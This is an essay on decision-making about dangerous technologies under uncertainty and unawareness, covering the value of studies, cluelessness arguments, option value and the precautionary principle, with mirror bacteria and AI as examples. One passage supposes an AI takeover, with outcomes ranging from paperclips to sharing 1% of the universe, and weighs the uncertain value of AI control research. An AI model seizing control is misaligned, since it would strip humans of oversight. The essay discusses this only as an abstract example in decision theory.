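Every step of a search takes time and money, so a team has to decide how much searching is worthwhile. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −60. Going ahead has an expected value of

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = +3.

Now suppose a study can reveal in advance which case holds. The team goes ahead and gains 10 if the news is good, and abandons the project and loses nothing if it is bad. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The study adds 6, so it is worth doing if the losses from spending, delay and anything else total less than 6. If each year of waiting reduced the benefit by 1, the team should be willing to wait more than six years for the answer.

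The study is valuable only because it might change the decision, so it is worth most when the decision is nearly balanced. Without a study, the team in this table goes ahead only if the expected value is positive.

| Chance of the bad case | Value without the study | Value with the study | What the study adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.3 | 9.9 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 14% | 0.2 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
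| 50% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Real studies can be wrong. If a study of the original project is right 80% of the time in both the good and the bad case, and the team goes ahead only if the result is favorable, the expected value is 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 60 = +6, so the study adds only 3. If the study is right 60% of the time, it adds nothing, because a warning would raise the chance of the bad case only to about 14.3%, the point at which going ahead and giving up have the same expected value.

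For mirror bacteria, some of the most useful studies are safe. Researchers can test how isolated mirror molecules, which can't reproduce, interact with the immune system. Adamala and colleagues recommend such work, and critics who doubt the danger have asked for it too. The results could change some minds on both sides.

They could not settle everything. As The Straits Times acknowledges, nobody can confirm how mirror bacteria would fare in the wild without creating them, and the experiment might cause the catastrophe that it was meant to investigate. Suppose the bad case is worth −1,000 instead of −60. The project then has an expected value of −91, so the team should refuse it. A harmless study would still add 9, because it might show that the project was safe after all. But if the study itself has a probability *r* of causing the catastrophe when the bad case holds, it adds only

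9 − 0.1 × *r* × 1,000 = 9 − 100*r*,

which is negative if *r* is above 9%. If the project's benefit is 1 instead of 10, as it might be when other methods can supply the rest, *r* has to be below 0.9%. The less there is to gain from a technology, the less risk anyone should take to find out whether it is safe.

A study can also be dangerous because of what it teaches other people. Esvelt says that the main uncertainty about mirror life is now which bacterium would do the most harm, rather than whether mirror life would be dangerous. Identifying that bacterium would hardly change the decision not to build mirror life, and the information would be most valuable to someone planning an attack.

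## Deciding when more considerations may be undiscovered

Even a careful team has to stop searching at some point and decide, though the next argument might have changed its mind. Bostrom saw no clear reason to think he had found all the crucial considerations about nanotechnology. Several people who were excited about mirror bacteria in 2019 had changed their minds within a few years. If earlier arguments reversed the answer, later ones may too, and a decision-maker can allow for that without knowing what those arguments will be.

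### Discounting for the next reversal

Suppose a project seems to be worth *V*, but there is a probability *r* that some undiscovered consideration would turn this value into −*V*. The expected value is then

(1 − *r*) × *V* − *r* × *V* = (1 − 2*r*) × *V*,

which is 0.4*V* if *r* is 0.3 and zero if *r* is 0.5. If there are several such considerations, each with an independent probability *r* of reversing the sign, the factor (1 − 2*r*) applies once for each. With ten of them and *r* at 0.1, only about 11% of the original value is left.

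As long as *r* is below 0.5, this discount never makes a good project bad, but it can change which project is best. A project that seems to be worth 10, with *r* at 0.3, is worth 4 after the discount. A more familiar project that seems to be worth 5, with *r* at 0.05, is worth 4.5.

The discount also explains Bostrom's advice, in his 2014 talk, to change one's estimates by less than a new argument seems to require. Suppose an argument appears to lower a project's value from +10 to −10. If *r* is 0.3 both before and after, the discounted value falls from +4 to −4, a change of 8 instead of 20. The team should still regret having started. But if abandoning the project would have a value of −5, the team should finish it, whereas without the discount it would have abandoned it.

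For a dangerous technology, the two values are rarely equal and opposite. If the undiscovered consideration would turn +10 into −500, as in the earlier invented example, going ahead has a negative expected value once *r* exceeds 1.96%. But if a technology seems to be worth −500 and might really be worth +10, its expected value is still −41 when *r* is 90%. Someone who suspects she has missed something therefore has much more reason to doubt a decision to build such a technology than a decision not to.

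All of this requires an estimate of *r*, which is hard to get. We can't estimate it from the nanotechnology ladder, because Bostrom chose that example to show how often a conclusion can reverse, and he left out the ordinary arguments that would only have adjusted the conclusion. A better estimate would require counting every argument people considered and how many changed the decision. Even then, the rate might fall as people run out of new concepts, or rise as technology moves further from anything they have experienced.

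The arguments people have found are also a biased sample. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, points out that people who like to act may think more readily of reasons to act, and cautious people of dangers. The arguments someone comes across also depend on her interests and whom she talks to. The synthetic biologists who met in 2019 could easily list uses for mirror bacteria, but nobody at the meeting studied immunity.

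A reversal can also come from a new argument about who counts morally. Bostrom mentioned that insects, if they are sentient, are so numerous that a policy's effect on them might outweigh its effect on people. He raised the same possibility about processes inside AI systems, if some of these have moral status. An estimate of *r* has to cover such arguments as well as new facts about what could go wrong.

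West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, is more hopeful. He suggests that people often know the relevant facts but have not had time to work out what follows from them. In his model, they can estimate and limit how much they are missing. His account fits mirror bacteria quite well, since immunologists already knew that many immune receptors are handed. It fits less well when nobody knows the relevant facts and more thinking would not reveal them.

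### Uncertainty and unawareness

Uncertainty means not knowing which of several possibilities is true, while unawareness means not having thought of some of them. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who considers releasing a moth to destroy prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She is uncertain whether the moth will eat the cactus and unaware that it might eat native plants instead. Australians released such a moth in the 1920s and it did destroy the cactus, but some other species they introduced to control pests turned out badly.

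An overlooked consideration can also count in favour of what people are already doing. Iceland's first hydropower plant opened in 1904. The people responsible were arguably right to build it, even though they did not know one of the best reasons to do so, which is that burning coal warms the climate.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can predict that they will become aware of new possibilities, even though they can't predict which ones. A government considering stratospheric geoengineering, for example, has good reason to expect surprises. Steele and Stefánsson think people can take such expectations into account without departing too radically from the standard theory of rational decisions. If they are right, a rough discount for undiscovered considerations is a sensible start.

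DiGiovanni draws a far more radical conclusion for people who want to choose between acts impartially, by weighing all the consequences for everyone, however distant in space or time. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) restates the argument in three premises.

The normative premise is that to justify preferring one act to another on these grounds, someone needs a reason to expect that an idealized version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give the first a higher expected value. A strong feeling or a rule of thumb isn't enough unless she can explain why it is a guide to the total consequences.

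The conceptual premise is that she has no such reason if her understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Some outcomes have never occurred to her, and she can describe others only vaguely. "AI takes over", for instance, includes a future in which the AI fills the reachable universe with paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1% of it. Suppose these are worth 0 and 100. If she could reasonably weight them 80% and 20%, or 20% and 80%, the expected value of a takeover is 20 with the first weights and 80 with the second. DiGiovanni thinks any single number would be arbitrary and that she should therefore use the whole range.

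In DiGiovanni's view, her evidence doesn't determine a correct number between 20 and 80, so she wouldn't find one by thinking harder. She is justified in preferring one act to another only if it has a higher expected value under every reasonable set of weights. If it is better under some and worse under others, the two acts are incomparable.

Being incomparable is different from being equally good. If a project were exactly as good as doing nothing, a bonus of 1 would make it better. But if its value ranges from −30 to +50, the bonus shifts the range to between −29 and +51, and the project still can't be ranked against doing nothing.

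The empirical premise is that real decisions have ranges this wide. People know very little about how superintelligence would develop or what a spacefaring civilization would be like. They have also been bad at working out what is good for the whole future, since they keep finding considerations that reverse the answer. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest, as a comparison, that someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and never have thought of advancing science.

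DiGiovanni's worked example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they try to. The research might make a permanent AI takeover less likely, but it might also speed up AI or make companies complacent. He guesses that it could lower the chance of a takeover by as much as 2 percentage points or raise it by as much as 1. If avoiding a takeover is worth 1,000 units and nothing else matters, the research is worth between −10 and +20. He says he made up the exact numbers, which is the point, because nobody has grounds for more precise ones.

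He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring one act to another on the basis of all their consequences. This conclusion doesn't support abstaining from dangerous technologies, because abstaining is an act too. People can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate that don't depend on what happens in a million years.

The conclusion depends mostly on the empirical premise. If the research on AI control could at worst have no effect, its value would range from 0 to +20, and it would clearly be worth doing. Whether its value could be negative depends entirely on which pessimistic guesses count as reasonable. DiGiovanni gives good reasons to take such guesses seriously, but he has no independent way to decide how pessimistic they can be.

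### Cluelessness

Philosophers call the inability to tell which act would have the best consequences overall "cluelessness." Greaves distinguished a simple and a complex form in *Cluelessness* (2016). Deciding whether to help a stranger across the road involves the simple form. Helping delays her slightly, which may change whom she meets and eventually who is born, perhaps including a tyrant. But walking past is just as likely to have that effect, so it is reasonable to ignore the possibility.

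Cluelessness is complex when there are particular reasons to expect large effects in both directions but no clear way to weigh them. Faster economic growth might bring dangerous technologies sooner, but it might also make people willing to pay more for safety. These effects don't cancel out just because it is hard to tell which is larger.

DiGiovanni extends complex cluelessness to effects that nobody has thought of. He argues that we have no grounds for assuming that these effects cancel out exactly, because each discovery is evidence about what remains undiscovered. After learning that mirror bacteria might evade the immune system, for instance, it would be odd to keep assuming that the remaining surprises were exactly as likely to be good as bad. He doesn't claim that they are mostly bad.

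In his view, ordinary decisions avoid this problem because people understand how the things involved work and have a long record of success with similar decisions. A driver who brakes for a child knows what brakes do, and drivers have used them successfully for more than a century. Some overlooked possibility might make braking the wrong way to protect the child, but it is too unlikely to matter.

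This applies only to the local goal of protecting the child. DiGiovanni's argument implies that the driver can't say whether braking is better for the whole future of the universe. She should brake for some other reason, such as the child's own interests.

Several philosophers conclude that one of DiGiovanni's premises must be false, because they are less confident in the premises than in the claim that some acts have better consequences overall than others. He replies that nobody can directly perceive the balance of all an act's consequences, so confidence about that balance must come from knowing what the consequences are. His reply is fair when applied to the whole future, but most regulators are trying to prevent disasters in the next few decades, and for them the ranges should be much narrower.

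The range of estimates may still be wide. In Clancy's study, the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk differed by more than a hundredfold, and a decision that depends on which group is right is not much like braking.

### Replies from 2026

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as possible, held a competition for the best critiques of the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition received 76 essays but did not significantly change the judges' minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so this is only weak evidence that the essays failed.

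In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) asks where understanding becomes too coarse to justify a preference. He imagines a train whose stations are decisions, ordered from easiest to hardest. At the first station, a passenger can press a button that is certain to wipe out humanity, and one who considers extinction bad is surely justified in not pressing it. Later stations include stopping bioengineers from releasing a pandemic meant to kill everyone, stopping an American nuclear attack on Russia, and campaigning for governments to take nuclear risks more seriously.

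At each station it gets harder to rule out that a good deed will backfire. If people stop a disaster that humanity would have survived, they may also stop humanity from learning to prevent a worse one. Buhler compares this to putting out small forest fires, which can leave a forest more vulnerable to large ones. Bostrom similarly suggested in 2014 that small catastrophes might lead people to adopt better safeguards.

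No one can say exactly where to stop following the chain of reasoning. This does not refute DiGiovanni, because there can be clear cases on both sides of a blurred boundary. But he has to show that every real decision lies beyond that boundary, and some decisions about dangerous technologies seem to require much less of this reasoning than campaigning does. Someone who is able to release a mirror bacterium, and believes it would probably kill nearly everyone, needs only the view that extinction is bad to justify not releasing it, not a theory of the far future. Deciding whether to fund a mirror ribosome requires much more of this reasoning.

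Elliott Thornley won first prize for arguing that DiGiovanni's conclusion fails even if the ranges are as wide as he says. Suppose there are only two reasonable sets of weights. Under one, speeding up a technology is worth 10 and delaying it is worth 0, and under the other these values are reversed. A compromise is worth 4 under both. No two of these policies are comparable. But tossing a coin to choose between speeding up and delaying has an expected value of 5 under both sets, so it is better than the compromise, and at least one preference is justified.

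This can eliminate some bad options, but it does not help choose between speed and delay. Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, thought that being best under one set of weights is very weak support for a policy that may be terrible under another. He also doubted that people who accept ranges have to prefer the coin toss.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, would replace the yes-or-no test with degrees of preference. One of his suggestions is to divide the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The research on AI control, with a range of −10 to +20, has a midpoint of 5 and a half-width of 15, so it scores one third compared with doing nothing, which is modest support. On this measure, a low end just below zero would weaken a preference slightly instead of blocking it. A more extreme guess at the low end could still reverse the preference. If the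 range started at −30 instead of −10, for example, the midpoint would be −5. The midpoint also depends entirely on the ends of the range, which are vague, as Clifton objected.

Other replies do not require weighing every consideration. Aitchison (2026) argues in *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* that people should begin with the reasons for and against particular acts. On this view, if a vaccine would save children's lives, that is a reason to develop it, and anyone who objects should have to give a comparable reason against it. DiGiovanni accepts that such reasons exist but denies that having one settles what the reasons favor overall, because there may be equally weighty ones that nobody has examined.

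A related method, called bracketing, sets aside the consequences that people are clueless about and bases the decision on the rest. Bracketing might exclude the distant future, which Bostrom relies on when he argues that a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth millions of years of delay. The case against mirror bacteria would still hold, since they could kill people who are alive now. DiGiovanni doubts that the best versions of bracketing would give clear advice, because even a donation to fight malaria is good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

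*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares the argument for cluelessness with radical scepticism. Nobody can convince a determined sceptic that the external world exists, but it would be a mistake to stop believing in it. This comparison works against anyone who demands certainty, but less well against DiGiovanni, who asks only for better reasons on one side than on the other.

### Keeping options open

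Someone who is unsure whether to develop a dangerous technology may be able to leave the decision to people who will know more. Suppose the technology is worth either +10 or −10, and *r* is the probability that it is worth −10. Building it now has an expected value of (1 − 2*r*) × 10. Waiting until successors know which it is, and will build it only if it is good, has an expected value of (1 − *r*) × 10, which is higher by 10*r*.

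This is true for every *r* above zero. Even if reasonable estimates of *r* range from 0.2 to 0.8, waiting is better on all of them than building now or never building. So keeping the option open passes DiGiovanni's own test, provided that waiting has no other effects.

That is a large proviso. If the delay lowers the value of waiting by 3, waiting is better than building now only if *r* is above 0.3, and the answer is no longer clear when *r* could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. DiGiovanni thinks that real attempts to keep options open always have side effects, some of them large and hard to foresee. A laboratory that waits may let a less careful rival take the lead. The successors also have to be better informed and at least as wise as the people deciding now. It is reasonable to trust them on a question that ordinary research can answer, such as whether the immune system can detect a mirror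 molecule, but less reasonable if the delay would leave the decision to a dictator.

Bostrom's first piece of advice in 2014 was similar. He had no "crisp answer" to the problem of undiscovered considerations, but suggested that people avoid acting hastily, particularly in ways they can't undo. For a dangerous technology this usually favours waiting, because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build it. But deaths that the technology could have prevented can't be undone either, so the advice is least helpful when a technology might save many lives.

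He also recommended investing in more analysis, which is worthwhile if the results could change the decision and the analysts are free to recommend stopping.

Another suggestion was the moral parliament. Someone who isn't sure which moral theory is correct gives each theory a probability and imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain, and she does what they agree on. Suppose she gives the impersonal view a probability of 60% and the person-affecting view 40%. In the earlier example of the waiting rule, the impersonal view favoured waiting 14 years and the person-affecting view favoured going ahead at once. A simple majority vote would impose the full 14 years, but if the delegates bargain, the person-affecting side might accept a long wait in return for much more spending on treatments for ageing, which would help the people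 who have to wait.

Bostrom called the parliament a metaphor and thought it unlikely to produce a totally crazy result. That is an advantage when following a single moral theory can mean accepting a 97% risk of extinction. But the outcome depends on how the delegates bargain, which the metaphor leaves open. The parliament also deals only with doubt about known moral theories. A theory that nobody has thought of has no delegates, and a mistake about the facts could mislead all the delegates at once.

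Bostrom also suggested giving more weight to nearer and more convenient goals. If someone is partly selfish and partly altruistic, and her conclusions about what altruism requires keep reversing, he thought she should perhaps follow her selfish interests until those conclusions are stable. Although harmless for someone choosing between a hobby and a charity, this is bad advice for the head of an AI company, whose selfish interest may be to build something that endangers everyone else. A better nearby goal for such a person would be to avoid imposing serious risks on people who haven't agreed to them.

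His last suggestion was to improve civilization's ability to deliberate wisely, with less emphasis on gaining new powers and more on using them well. He admitted that a further crucial consideration could show that this was wrong too. Still, it has an advantage over most specific policies, because people who deliberate better are more likely to notice their mistakes. The suggestion is also very vague. A government could cite it to justify almost any university budget, or could follow it by paying independent scientists to look for dangers before funding a new technology.

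### The precautionary principle

Governments already have a rule, the precautionary principle, for acting before the evidence is complete. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when the threatened damage is serious or irreversible. This version allows precautions but doesn't say how strong they should be. Stronger versions prohibit a technology until its developers show that it is safe.

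The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle would prohibit everything, including the precautions it requires, since forgoing a technology also carries risk. Nuclear power is an example. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes about 35 early deaths and a projected 4,000 cancer deaths to the Chernobyl accident, though some other estimates are much higher. It also cites an estimate that pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010. On those figures, three such accidents a year would have killed fewer people than those plants did. A country that rejected nuclear power as a precaution and burned coal instead may have chosen the more dangerous option.

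Bostrom makes a similar point by comparing humanity's present condition to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket was stable on the launch pad and could be stable again in space, but it can't stay where it is by burning as little fuel as possible. If humanity's condition is unstable in the same way, as he thinks, then leaving things as they are is also a gamble and needs to be justified like any other policy.

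The objection defeats a rule that looks at the risks of only one option, but precaution can still be justified because the risks of acting and of abstaining are often very different in size. Coal kills many people every year, but the survivors can switch to something else, whereas nobody would be left to change course after a technology caused human extinction. When Adamala and colleagues asked that nobody create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they are safe, they put the burden of proof on the developer, as a strong precautionary principle would. This is reasonable for mirror bacteria because we lose so little by going without them. Justifying the same burden of proof for superintelligence would take a much longer argument about what happens in the meantime, since superintelligence might cure diseases that kill millions of people.

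### Collingridge's dilemma

Precautions are also easier to take while a technology is new. The British scholar David Collingridge pointed out around 1980 that people can easily control a new technology but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it and will resist any change. Undiscovered considerations therefore tend to come to light when it is hardest to act on them.

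*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with several decades of experience and finds that people have often escaped it. A new technology may cause harm in a familiar way. A new factory, for example, still emits known pollutants, which regulators know how to limit. Regulators usually start late, as they did with cars, when millions of polluting vehicles were already on the road. But they can catch up as long as the damage is gradual and reversible.

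Civil aviation and nuclear power escaped for another reason. Their worst accidents are rare and hard to predict, but both industries have relatively few facilities or standard designs, and competent organizations run the operations. Engineers could add several layers of protection, and operators could learn from one another's small failures, though this works only if the early failures are survivable.

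According to the article, control is hardest when a technology causes harm in a new way, when the risk depends on how people respond to it, or when the technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined. AI seems to have all these features. Mirror bacteria are a more hopeful case, because researchers identified the danger by reasoning and by studying harmless molecules, before any industry had developed around the organisms. The article lists risks from research itself among those that are easier to manage.

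Collingridge's remedy was to favour technologies that people can easily correct or abandon if they turn out to be harmful. An AI company can apply this when it decides how to release a model. If it offers the model only through its own servers, it can withdraw the model when someone discovers a new danger, whereas it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Publishing the model for download has benefits too, such as letting outside researchers study it, but the company can do that later if no serious danger comes to light.
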